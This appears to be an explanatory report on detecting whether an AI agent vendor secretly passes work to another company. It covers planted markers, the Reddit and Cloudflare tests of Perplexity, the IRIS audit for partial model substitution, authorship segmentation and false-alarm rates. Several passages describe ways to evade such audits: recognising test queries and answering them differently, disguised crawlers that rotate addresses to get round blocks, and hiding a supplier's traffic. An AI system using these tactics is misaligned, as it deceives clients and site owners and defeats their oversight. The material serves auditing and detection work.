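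Repeated answers from one model resemble each other more closely than answers from different models do. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for estimates from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

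One matching answer is weak evidence of which model did the work. When Fang and colleagues tested four models, each model repeated 84% to 93% of its stored answers, but the other three also gave 44% to 79% of the same answers. If the claimed model repeats an answer 90% of the time and another model gives it 60% of the time, a match favours the claimed model by only 1.5 to 1. The audit succeeds because it combines hundreds of answers, while a client who has found a single wrong sales figure has only one.

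A mistake is more useful for identifying who did the work if other agents rarely make it. If the second company's agent makes it 90% of the time and other agents make it 1% of the time, the mistake is 90 times as likely to appear when the second company's agent did the work. But a wrong figure for Polish sales may also come from a web page that both agents read, in which case it doesn't show which of them did the work. The client would need to look for the figure online before drawing any conclusion about models.

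An answer marked wrong is sometimes correct. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same "wrong" answer to six of 198 difficult science questions. Two of those answers were correct but in a format the answer key did not accept. In another case, the models gave an energy per mole where the key had the same quantity per gram.

Even an almost perfect match between two models' answers does not show who ran either model. Kim and colleagues, who knew of no publicly stated link between Writer's Palmyra X v3 and Google's text-unicorn, found that the two chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Forty Questions* (2026) compared models' one-word answers and found that a later Writer model, Palmyra X5, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. The paper notes that this does not prove that either model derives from the other.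 Even if one did, the answers would not show whether Writer ran the model itself or sent each request to another company.

### Failures that name a supplier

Some failures point to a company directly, whichever model it uses. Suppose the heat-pump report has an error message where a table should be, saying that a quota was exceeded and giving the address of the second company's server. The client can interpret this without reference samples or statistics, but still has to rule out that the agent copied the message from a web page or invented it, since a language model can write a convincing error message. A request number that the second company recognises as its own would be much better evidence. The message may also come from a search engine or a storage service, which would count as sub-delegation only under the loose definition.

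Outages are a less direct clue. If the vendor's agent fails whenever the second company's service fails, the vendor may depend on that service. Suppose the vendor's agent is normally unavailable 1% of the time, and it is down during three separate outages at the second company. If the failures were independent, the chance of this would be one in a million. They may well not be, because both companies might rent machines from the same cloud provider or call the same company's model, and a failure there would stop both. The client could check whether other customers of that provider or model company had trouble at the same times. A vendor with a backup supplier might show no interruption.

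None of the experiments with AgentProv, LIDAR, CAPTA or Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting tested whether tool choices or mistakes identify who did the work. The failed calls that Le and colleagues found in Claude Code are similar evidence, but they appeared only as a delay and did not identify the second model.

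## Can planted markers and outside records show that a third party was involved?

A client receives an error message naming the second company only by luck, but it can try to produce equally direct evidence on purpose by planting a marker. The client puts unique information where it can travel by only one route, gives the vendor agent a task, and checks whether the information reappears or who fetches it.

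The heat pump manufacturer could set up a web page with an unguessable URL, mention the URL only in its instructions to the vendor agent, and log the IP address of every visitor. If a machine belonging to the second company opens the page, that company got the link from the vendor somehow, most likely because the vendor agent included it in a request for help.

The server could also vary the page according to the visitor's network. Suppose the page lists past sales figures and a reference number to use when citing them. Visitors from the vendor's own network get one number, visitors from the second company's network get another, and everyone else gets a third. If the second company's number appears in the finished report, the second company's machines probably fetched the page. This marker can survive even if the vendor agent rewrites every sentence and removes all traces of the original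 style, because the agent has to copy a reference number exactly or leave it out.

### What one hit is worth

A hit is valuable because it would almost never happen by chance. Suppose the second company's number appears in half of the reports that company researched. An eight-digit number has a one in 100 million chance of being guessed, so a hit would then be 50 million times as likely with the second company's help as without it.

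In practice, leaks are a much bigger risk than lucky guesses. A search engine may have stored a copy of the page, the server may have assigned a visitor to the wrong company, or somebody at the client may have put the number in an email. If the chance of a misleading hit from all such causes is one in 1,000, a hit is 500 times as likely with the second company's help as without it, but only five times as likely if that chance is one in ten. A longer number would not help, because the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how exclusive the route is.

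Response times provide evidence far more slowly. In the earlier example, a hand-off added 3 seconds to tasks whose times had a standard deviation of 15 seconds. Even if the client knew the vendor's average in-house time exactly, each passed-on task would on average add only δ²/2σ² = 9/450 = 0.02 to the natural logarithm of the same ratio. The logarithm of 500 is about 6.2, so the client would need about 310 timings to match a single hit with a ratio of 500, and about 80 to match a hit with a ratio of five. Repeating the marker test might not raise that lower ratio much, because a leak that caused one misleading hit could easily cause the next.

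A report without the number is evidence that the vendor worked alone, but it is much weaker than the evidence a report with the number gives that the second company was involved. Half of the reports that the second company researched would also lack the number, so a report is only about twice as likely to lack it if the vendor worked alone.

### Reddit's test post

Reddit planted a marker to find out how Perplexity was getting Reddit's content. Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that searches the web and uses a language model to write replies with citations. Reddit has licensed its content to Google and OpenAI but not to Perplexity.

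According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), Reddit told Perplexity in May 2024 to stop scraping its site (copying pages with automated software). Perplexity answered that it did not train models on Reddit content and would respect Reddit's robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Perplexity's citations of Reddit then increased forty-fold. An outside observer guessed that the companies had signed a licensing deal, which Reddit denies. If Reddit is right, the observer drew the wrong conclusion from a real pattern.

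Reddit suspected that Perplexity was getting Reddit posts from Google's search results pages, which show snippets of them. Google's SearchGuard system is meant to block automated visitors from these pages, but three companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, allegedly get past it and collect the pages in bulk. To test its suspicion, Reddit created a post that it says only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's contents. Reddit, which compared the post to a marked banknote, sued Perplexity and the three other companies in October 2025.

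Reddit was in much the same position as a client that sends a test task: it questioned Perplexity as any user might, saw only the answers, and controlled the place where it had planted the marker. The result is much stronger evidence than a similarity in style or an unusual delay. A language model cannot produce the contents of a hidden post by chance, and a few hours is too short for the post to have reached the model through ordinary training. Some system must have fetched the post, or a copy of it, and supplied it to the answer engine.

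The test shows that the post came through Google only if Google's crawler alone could reach it. Reddit describes the test in three sentences and does not explain how it kept everyone else out. SerpApi has since supported part of Reddit's premise, probably unintentionally, in antitrust counterclaims over Reddit's arrangement with Google. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the counterclaims allege that Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access to Reddit on 1 July 2024. If so, the post is unlikely to have been copied from one of those search engines.

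One of Reddit's later allegations slightly weakens the premise. In January 2026, Reddit detected a surge of requests from home internet addresses and came to suspect that one of the defendants was also scraping its servers directly. A scraper that could reach the test post directly would not have needed Google. But the surge came months after the test, and Reddit may have hidden the post well enough to stop direct scrapers too.

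Reddit could have made the test more convincing by adding two posts, one closed to every crawler and one open only to Bing's. If Perplexity's answers had included the Google-only post but neither of the others, a leak inside Reddit or a direct scrape would have been much less plausible.

### Which company fetched the post?

Reddit concluded that Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants" had scraped Google's results. The test could not show who had done the scraping, because the same answers would have appeared if Perplexity had scraped Google itself, bought the results from any of the other three defendants, or bought them from a company Reddit had never heard of.

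Reddit's other evidence doesn't settle the question either. SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer, along with KPMG, Morgan Stanley and the United Nations, but the list doesn't show what any of them bought. According to figures Reddit obtained from Google by subpoena, SerpApi made about 1.84 billion automated visits to results pages with Reddit content from 1 to 13 July 2025, Oxylabs made 0.78 billion and AWMProxy made 0.48 billion. Any of the three could therefore have picked up a new post quickly, but the totals don't show which customers received the pages.

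Google could have distinguished the suppliers by showing each a different version of the snippet, as the heat pump manufacturer's server does with its reference numbers. Reddit controlled the post but not the results page, so every supplier would have collected the same text.

The defendants' first replies were mostly about whether anyone may restrict public information. Search Engine Journal reported that Perplexity wrote that it summarises Reddit discussions and cites the threads "just like people share links to posts". In Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025), Perplexity called the lawsuit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI. SerpApi said it strongly disagreed with the allegations, and Oxylabs said no company should claim to own public data that does not belong to it. None of the replies Bloomberg quoted addressed the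 test post.

In its first motion to dismiss the case, Perplexity objected to the number of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). The company also argued that merely buying scraped data does not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works.

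In a second motion that March, Perplexity (2026) called Reddit's conclusion from the test post "speculation in the alternative". It pointed out that Reddit had given no details of any agreement with SerpApi and could not identify which searches Perplexity had run and when, or which posts it had received. A planted marker does leave these questions open, but Perplexity's objections do not explain how the post got into its answers.

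According to Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), Perplexity also argued that the only proper inference from the test was that it had "received" the post from another defendant. Perplexity was disputing what Reddit's allegations could support, without admitting that this had happened. A vendor would usually prefer the client to believe that it did the work alone, but Perplexity was better off if a supplier had fetched the post, because it argued that only the company that bypasses a barrier is liable. Reddit wanted the court to infer that Perplexity had bypassed the barrier itself. A vendor's account of who did the work may therefore depend on which answer helps it.

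At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed DMCA claims against Perplexity and SerpApi to go ahead, as Whitford reported in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives a fuller account. The judge dismissed one DMCA claim against SerpApi and two state-law claims. He found it plausible that Perplexity itself had bypassed SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches with SerpApi's tool. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish who fetched the test post.

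The question was still open in early December 2026. According to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the judge had also let the main claim against Oxylabs proceed and had paused the exchange of evidence on SerpApi's counterclaim. The case continued without AWMProxy, which Reddit could not find. Contracts and search logs from Perplexity and the remaining suppliers could show which company fetched the post and on what terms.

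If Perplexity bought results from one of these companies, that would probably count as sub-delegation only under the loose definition, as would any other use of a search service. Reddit's test is therefore good evidence that markers can reveal an outside source of data, but only indirect evidence that they can reveal an outside agent.

### Cloudflare's test domains

Cloudflare tested Perplexity two months before Reddit sued, and it could also see who fetched the marker. Cloudflare filters traffic for websites, so requests to its customers' sites pass through its network. Some customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites even though they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers.

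*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare bought several new domains and put pages on them. No search engine had indexed the domains, and Cloudflare had not made them public in any discoverable way. Cloudflare forbade all crawlers in robots.txt, blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, and asked Perplexity about each domain. Perplexity's answers gave details of the exact content of the pages.

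Cloudflare's logs suggested how Perplexity had got the information. When a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the software changed addresses and networks when it met restrictions.

When Cloudflare blocked the disguised browser as well, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and lacked details from the original pages. This is good evidence that the browser had been supplying those details, whoever was running it. When Cloudflare ran the test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT's crawler read robots.txt and stopped, and no other crawler followed. Asking about a new domain therefore does not automatically trigger visits from disguised browsers.

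Cloudflare also used machine learning and network signals to fingerprint the disguised browser, and found it visiting tens of thousands of other domains. It attributed all of this traffic to Perplexity and put it at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed the wrong company. It said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, an outside service that runs web browsers for its customers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If so, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it.

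Both companies could be partly right. The visits to the test domains followed questions to Perplexity, and the answers included content from the pages, so the browser was very probably working for Perplexity then. But similar browsers elsewhere may not all have been. If Cloudflare's fingerprint matched BrowserBase's software in general, the count would have included traffic from all of BrowserBase's customers. Corral and colleagues report the daily totals but not the number of visits to the test domains, so their post does not show how much of the traffic they had tied directly to a question.

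The reply also revealed an outside supplier that Cloudflare had not named. Corral and colleagues describe the disguised browser as Perplexity's own. If BrowserBase was running it, Cloudflare had recorded visits from another company and mistaken them for the vendor's. A client that relied on Cloudflare's interpretation would have concluded that Perplexity fetched the pages itself. (The figure of 45,000 is Perplexity's own, and BrowserBase's billing records would be better evidence.)

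A client can avoid the problem with the daily totals by counting only visits to its own markers. If it creates a new page for each question and the page gets a visit seconds after the question, the client has good reason to think the question prompted the visit, but it still has to find out who the visitor was.

### Identifying the visitor

A server log records the name that visiting software gives itself and the network address it connects from. The name is poor evidence because anyone can set it to anything. Forrester (2026), in *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, checked the logs of a brand-new website and found that most of the traffic claiming to come from AI assistants was fake. The share was even higher for traffic claiming to come from Google's crawler. A client that relied on names alone could therefore accuse a company whose software had never visited the site.

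A new domain may also be less private than it seems, judging by Forrester's logs. Crawlers can find one soon after its owner sets it up, partly because public logs usually list the names of sites with security certificates. A marker is probably safer on a page with a long random address on an existing website, because the public logs don't include the full address.

A network address is harder to fake than a name, but it often leads only to a cloud provider that rents machines to thousands of companies, possibly including both the vendor and the second company. If the visitor uses a residential proxy, the address belongs to a stranger's phone or home router. This is why Reddit could count the extra requests in January 2026 but could not attribute them to a particular defendant.

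A visit from an unfamiliar company may also be unrelated to the task. Email and chat services often open links automatically to check them for malicious software. The client can test for this by including a second link that the task gives no reason to open. If the same visitor opens both links within a second or two, it is probably a scanner.

Cryptographic signatures would identify visitors much more reliably. According to Corral and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent already signs its web requests under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. If the client gave a link only to the heat pump vendor and the page got a visit with a valid ChatGPT Agent signature, the client would know that ChatGPT Agent had opened the link, but not whether the vendor's agent, one of the vendor's employees or the second company had sent it. The client could also put questions on the page for the visitor to answer, as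 in CAPTA, but the answers would identify a model, not a company.

### Names left in traffic and files

Some identifying information reaches users even though nobody planted it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. A model identifier in network traffic revealed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from Moonshot AI.

A style test might well have missed this, since LLMmap usually failed to identify the parents of modified models. An identifier is easier to interpret, but a company may keep an old one after replacing the model behind it, or choose a misleading one on purpose. Cursor had little reason to invent an identifier that made its own model look less original, so in this case it was fairly good evidence.

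Because Kimi K2.5 is an open model, Composer 2's use of it does not mean that customers' code reached Moonshot. Cursor may have run the model on its own machines, without any sub-delegation. If a hosting company ran it for Cursor, that would count as sub-delegation under the loose definition, but the outside party would be the hosting company, not Moonshot. To find out who ran the model, a user would need a different kind of identifier, such as the hosting company's address or an account number on its service.

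The heat pump client is unlikely to see any such identifier, because it sees none of the vendor agent's traffic with other companies. But it does receive a file, and documents and spreadsheets can record an author, a company, the software that produced them and the time of creation. If the report's properties name the second company as its author, the client has an obvious lead. If a spreadsheet was created before the client placed its order, the vendor may have reused earlier work or bought it from someone else.

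File properties can mislead too. If the vendor bought a template from the second company, the author's name shows only who designed the layout. A file will normally carry the vendor's details if the vendor agent created it from the second company's notes.

A provider that watermarks its model's text may be able to recognise that text later, but the client usually needs the provider's key or detection tool to do so. Like a style test, a watermark would identify the model, not the company that used it. Rewriting also weakens a watermark, so one in the second company's notes might not survive in the finished report.

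### When the sub-delegate touches nothing

A marker can reveal a sub-delegate only if the sub-delegate encounters it. The second company might research the heat pump market using only official statistics and trade magazines, without ever opening the client's page. Or the vendor agent might open the page itself and copy the sales figures into its request to the second company. In that case, the log would show only the vendor's address and the report would contain the vendor's version of the reference number, just as if the vendor had done all the work itself.

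The client could put the marker in the task instead. For example, it could give the product launch an invented project name and mention that name on an obscure public page. If the second company's agent receives the name and looks it up, it may find the page and appear in the log. This fails if the vendor agent leaves the name out of its request, or if the second company's agent has no reason to look it up. Search engines and unrelated crawlers can also find the page, so a visit is weaker evidence that the vendor agent passed the name on.

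A vendor that wants to hide a supplier can route all the supplier's web traffic through its own network. Every visit to the client's page would then appear to come from the vendor, so the server would always give out the vendor's reference number. The vendor could also tell the supplier not to visit the client's websites.

Many tasks don't require anyone to visit a website. If the manufacturer asks for a German translation of an installation manual, the vendor agent can send the text to another company's agent or to a freelance translator. Either can do the work from the text alone, so neither would come across markers planted on the client's website.

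## Can a client detect that only part of the work was passed on?

A vendor may pass on only part of its work. It may send some whole reports to the second company, perhaps when its own machines are busy, and write the rest itself. Or it may send out one piece of every report, such as the research, and do the rest in-house. Either way, the client has less to find than in most of the experiments described so far, where another model produced every answer. In the first case, the reports the vendor wrote itself contain no trace of the second company. In the second, each report may contain a trace, but the vendor's own model has usually rewritten the second company's material.

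### When some tasks go out whole

A mixture model describes a vendor that passes on some tasks and keeps others:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

P is the distribution of answers the vendor produces itself, R is the distribution of answers from the second company, Q is the distribution of answers the client receives, and ε is the share of tasks the vendor passes on. If the vendor passes on one report in ten, ε is 0.1, and any given report has a 90% chance of coming from P and a 10% chance of coming from R. (Model Equality Testing uses P for the suspect and Q for the reference, which is the reverse of the notation here.)

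Tests that compare averages need many more tasks when ε is small. In the earlier example, a hand-off added 3 seconds to each task, and the client needed about 310 tasks in each group to detect it. If the vendor passes on only a tenth of the tasks, the average rises by 0.3 seconds, and the client needs about 31,000 tasks in each group.

The client can do better by looking for individual answers that the vendor would rarely produce itself. Passing on only part of the work makes such answers less frequent, but each one is still just as unusual.

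### Counting untypical answers

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present an audit of this kind, called IRIS. They designed it for gateways that advertise one model and secretly send some requests to a cheaper one. It has four steps:

1. The auditor asks for something random, such as 16 coin flips written as ones and zeros, or eight random digits. As in the five-question audit, each model has its own favourites. One open model, set to reason as little as possible, began 41% of its digit strings with 274.
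2. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model and from other candidates, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier uses measurements such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs of repeated digits are. For each new answer, it estimates the probability that the claimed model wrote it. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a less typical answer gets a higher score.
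3. The auditor sets a threshold that few of the claimed model's own answers exceed, and counts how many of the suspect's answers exceed it.
4. The auditor estimates ε from the count.

The estimate in the last step is

ε̂ = (f − α) / (q − α)

where f is the share of the suspect's answers that are untypical, α is the share for the reference, and q is the share for the substitute.

Suppose that 2% of the reference's answers are untypical and 30% of the substitute's are. If the vendor passes on a tenth of the tasks, the client should expect 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% of the answers to be untypical. The client needs about 215 queries to distinguish 4.8% from 2% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, using a normal approximation. An exact calculation gives 236 queries, with the client raising an alarm if nine or more answers are untypical.

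If the vendor passes on everything, the rate is 30%, and the approximation gives five queries. That is too few, because the client would have to raise the alarm at a single untypical answer, and an honest vendor would produce at least one among five answers about 10% of the time. The exact number is nine queries, with an alarm at two untypical answers. The client therefore needs about 26 times as many queries to detect a vendor that passes on a tenth of its work as to detect one that passes on all of it.

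If 12 of the 236 answers are untypical, f is 5.1% and the estimate of ε is 3.1 / 28, or 11%. Because 12 is a small count, the true value of ε could easily be anywhere from 1% to 21%. A client that doesn't know which substitute the vendor uses doesn't know q either, but it can assume the extreme case in which all of the substitute's answers are untypical, which gives a cautious estimate of 3%.

Smaller shares quickly become expensive to detect. At an ε of 0.05, the client needs about 750 queries, because it has to pick out a small excess over the 2% of untypical answers that the reference produces anyway. If the reference almost never produced one, a single untypical answer would be enough to raise the alarm, and the number of queries would be

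n = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing a real case. With an ε of 0.1, a q of 30% and a δ of 20%, this gives 54 queries. The catch is that the client has to know that the reference's rate is so low. To keep false positives below 5% over 54 queries, the rate must be under about one in 1,000, and the client would need more than 3,000 reference answers without a single untypical one to be confident of that. The heat-pump client has no such reference.

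### How well IRIS works

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models that they reached through OpenRouter. They took real answers from each model and mixed them in known proportions, so that one model stood in for another on some of the requests. This gave 272 combinations of claimed model and substitute. They set aside 54 of these because the substitute's answers too rarely looked untypical of the claimed model. Many of the 54 involved close relatives, such as different sizes of Qwen3. For the rest, the average power with 80 requests was:

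| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Power when the substitute is on the auditor's list | Power when it is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% |

The average false positive rate with a listed substitute was 1.7%. These are good results for 80 short requests, and the auditor barely needs to know the substitute in advance. But a gateway that diverts one request in ten would usually go undetected. Results also varied widely between pairs. If the 54 excluded combinations count as failures, IRIS detected a 30% share with at least 95% power in only about half of all combinations. For example, IRIS never detected the substitution when GPT-4o-mini answered 30% of the requests meant for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

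False positives were just as uneven. Most combinations had none, but the worst had a rate of 56%, mainly because the auditor's sample from the honest model happened to contain no untypical answers, so the auditor expected none later. A stricter calculation reduced the worst rate to 39% and the average to 0.65%, but it also reduced the power at a 30% share from 85% to 78%.

Estimates of ε were typically within 0.04 of the true share when the substitute was on the list. Otherwise, the auditor got only a lower bound, which averaged 0.20 when the true share was 0.30.

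The researchers also used the same kind of random strings to compare companies that serve the same open model. They tested three models, each available from three or four companies on OpenRouter, and found differences in 14 of the 15 pairs of companies. Some of the companies had compressed the model to different precisions, but two that both advertised 8-bit precision for Mistral Nemo were also perfectly distinguishable, perhaps because their serving software differed. The only two companies that matched both served Llama 3.3 70B at 16-bit precision.

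This comparison treated each company's answers as a separate sample, so it didn't test mixtures. But it suggests how a mixture test could mislead a client. If a vendor rents one model from two hosting companies and switches between them, the test may find two sources of answers even though both run the advertised model. This counts as sub-delegation only under the loose definition.

*AgentProv*, which compares how often two endpoints choose each of several equivalent tools, also tested endpoints that sent only some requests to a substitute model. With GPT-4o-mini substituted for GPT-4o, the test detected the substitution when GPT-4o handled 40% of the requests, but not when it handled 50%. With GPT-5.4-mini substituted for GPT-5.4, the test succeeded when GPT-5.4 handled 30% of the requests and failed at 40%. In both cases, it would have missed a vendor that passed on half of its work.

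The main reason is that the test squares the differences between the two endpoints' choices. If the substitute handles half of the requests, each difference falls to a half and its square to a quarter, so as the share drops, the total soon becomes indistinguishable from random variation between samples. The tested pairs were also hard to tell apart, because a small model and a larger one from the same family choose similar tools. The distance between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini was less than a twentieth of the average distance between open models from different families. With the same noise, the test might detect a substitute from another family when it handles 10% to 15% of requests, but the experiments covered only these two pairs.

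### Which tasks does the vendor pass on?

The mixture model assumes that the vendor decides at random, independently for each task, whether to pass it on, but real vendors probably don't. A vendor that uses the second company only when it is short of capacity will pass on many tasks in a row and then none for days. Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of such runs for one pair of models, with 30% of requests going to the substitute. When the choices were independent, IRIS detected the substitute every time. When requests went to the same model in runs of about 16, it did so only 77% of the time, because 80 requests then contained only about five independent choices. The runs also meant that the 95% confidence intervals for ε contained the true share only 35% of the time. A client can reduce this problem by spreading its requests over several weeks.

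A vendor may also pass on only certain kinds of task, which can make detection easier. Suppose one in ten of the manufacturer's orders concerns Poland, and the vendor passes on all of those and nothing else. Over all orders, ε is 0.1, but over the Polish orders it is 1. With the rates in the earlier example, the client would need nine answers about Poland instead of 236 across all orders. However, the client has to decide how to divide the orders before it looks at the answers, because if it tries enough divisions afterwards, one group will look suspicious by chance.

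This also undermines any audit that relies on test queries. A vendor that outsources research has no reason to pass on a request for 16 coin flips, however many such requests the client sends. IRIS estimates ε, the share of test queries that went elsewhere. This equals the share of real work that went elsewhere only if the vendor passes on both at the same rate.

A dishonest vendor could exploit this by recognising the test queries and answering them with the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple text classifier recognised all 13 of their plain requests for random output and three of four disguised ones. Another filter looked for bare strings of ones and zeros in the answers, and they got past it by asking for the digits inside an invented line from a device log. But they regard a gateway that can identify the purpose of such requests as an unsolved problem.

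As a defence, they suggest attaching the test to real work by asking for each answer to begin with a few random digits. This would work against a vendor that forwards whole tasks and returns the answers unchanged, because the second company's model would write the digits. But it would be slow and expensive for a client that buys reports, since 236 reports at $50 each would cost $11,800. If the vendor's own model writes the final version, it may also write the digits, even if another model did the research.

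### When a piece of every task goes out

In the heat-pump case, the second company contributes to every report, but the vendor's own model writes the text. The second company's notes are only part of that model's input, so they affect the report's facts much more than its wording.

In the mixture model, ε is now 1, because the second company contributes to every report, but R is the distribution of reports that the vendor's model has rewritten, which may be very close to P. Suppose the rewrite reduces the rate of untypical answers from 30% to 4%, compared with 2% for work done entirely in-house. The client would then need about 390 reports to detect the difference, more than it needs for a vendor that passes on a tenth of its tasks whole and forwards the answers unedited.

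One experiment suggests that rewriting removes less than this argument implies. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model first paraphrased or translated the texts, and fell further when it summarised them, though it was still well above chance. The classifier must therefore have relied on something other than the wording. Sun and colleagues found, for instance, that ChatGPT tended to explain things in detail while Claude was more concise, and a paraphrase keeps most of that detail.

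A vendor's agent usually changes the supplier's notes more than a paraphrase would, because it selects from them, adds its own material and fits everything into the format the client ordered. The experiment with summaries is therefore probably the closest to its work. The classifier also chose from a short list of models and was trained on 10,000 sample answers from each. To train a similar one, the client would need many reports that the vendor's agent had written from each possible supplier's notes.

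The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to tell apart. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) cites several recent findings that different models' writing is converging, and concludes that attributing a text to a particular model has become much harder.

### Finding the joins in a text

The client has a better chance of detecting this if the vendor's agent pastes some of the second company's text into the report without rewriting it. The report then has two authors, and the client can look for the places where the author changes.

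Most of the recent work on this problem concerns documents written partly by people and partly by language models. *LA-CPD* (2026) points out that classifying a whole document may reveal that a model was involved but can't show where or how much. Its method scores every sentence with a detector of machine-written text and looks for a lasting change in the scores. A single unusual score means little, because scores vary widely even between neighbouring sentences by the same author.

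A standard way to find such a change is to keep a running total of how far each score lies above or below the average. Suppose six paragraphs of the heat-pump report score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, where a higher score means that the text looks more machine-written. The average is 0.55, and the running total is 0.35, 0.60, 0.95, 0.70, 0.35 and 0. It peaks after the third paragraph, so that is the most likely place for a join. The client would still have to check that the peak is higher than chance variation would produce.

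*Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) also looks for lasting changes of this kind, and *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human--LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) scores individual tokens instead of sentences. Such methods could help detect paragraphs that the vendor pasted in from a freelance analyst, but they are much less likely to help with paragraphs written by the second company's agent, because the surrounding text would also be machine-written.

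Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, studied texts by several AI agents, which is closer to what the client needs. They took conversations among teams of four to six agents, removed the agents' names and joined the messages into one text. The task was to identify which agent wrote each token. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were told how many agents there were, got 19% to 32% of the tokens right, hardly better than guessing. The agents had different roles but all ran on the same small Llama model. A vendor and a sub-delegate that use the same model would present a similar problem.

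A statistical method that compared each passage with a profile of each agent got 73% to 77% right. To use it, the client would need a profile of the second company's agent. The joins in these texts were also probably easy to find, since a method that only split the text at simple separators, such as paragraph breaks, scored as high as 71%. A report that the vendor's model has written in full has no such joins.

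Nian and colleagues got the best results, 82% to 87% accuracy, with a form of watermarking that needs the agents' cooperation. Each agent's software slightly shifts its choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor who holds all the keys can check which one fits each passage. The signal survives light editing. When the researchers translated the text into Chinese and back, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points, although in that test they told the auditor where one agent's text ended and the next began. Heavier rewriting weakens the signal more. As with signed records, a vendor that wanted to hide its supplier could leave the supplier out of the scheme.

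Another line of research tries to work out how the agents in a system are connected, but its methods usually start from information that a client lacks. Like the earlier attacks it defends against, *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer has obtained the messages the agents sent one another. *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer controls one of the agents.

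The client can at least ask for some of the intermediate work, such as the research notes, as a separate file. A careless vendor may forward the second company's notes unedited, and the client can then examine that company's wording, layout and file properties. A careful vendor will have its own model rewrite the notes as well.

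## How often would such tests raise false alarms or miss real cases?

Suppose the client runs one of these tests on the heat-pump vendor and gets a positive result. The probability that the vendor secretly passed on work depends on both the test's error rates and the share of vendors that do so.

If 50 of 1,000 vendors secretly sub-delegate, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 7% of the others would flag 45 vendors that sub-delegate and about 67 that don't. Only 40% of its flags would be correct. The 7% is AgentProv's false positive rate in its system prompt control. With a false positive rate of 1%, the test would wrongly flag only about 10 vendors, and 83% of its flags would be correct.

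Better detection would help much less. If a test caught all 50 but still flagged 7% of honest vendors, about 43% of its flags would be correct. The proportion of vendors that sub-delegate matters more. If only 10 of the 1,000 do, about 11% of the flags are correct, and the client cannot know whether the true number is 10 or 500.

A negative result is less reassuring when the test misses more real cases. The test in the example misses five sub-delegating vendors and clears about 884 honest ones, so a vendor that passes has a 0.6% chance of sub-delegating, down from 5% before the test. But IRIS, the audit that asks for random digits, caught only about 30% of gateways that diverted a tenth of their requests. If the test in the example had that detection rate, passing it would lower the chance from 5% to 3.8%.

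### Testing every month

A client that tests an honest vendor every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of flagging it at least once in a year. If the client has 20 honest vendors and tests each one this way, it should expect about 12 false alarms a year.

This assumes the twelve results are independent. They won't be if the false alarms have a lasting cause, such as an unusual system prompt. In the extreme case, the same 5% of honest vendors would fail every month and the rest would never fail. An honest vendor's chance of a false alarm during the year would then be only 5%, but repeating the test would not show the client that the alarm was false.

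One remedy is to divide the 5% by twelve and test at the 0.42% level each month. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm in a year at or below 5%, but the client needs nearly twice as many tasks for the same power. In the earlier example of a 3-second delay, each group would grow from about 310 tasks to about 610.

Another remedy is to keep a running score. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes e-values, which limit false alarms even if the auditor decides during testing when to stop. An e-value works like the payout of a fair bet that the vendor is dishonest. If the vendor is honest, a client that starts with $1 can't expect to make a profit, and its stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The client can therefore test for as long as it likes and raise the alarm only if the stake reaches $20.

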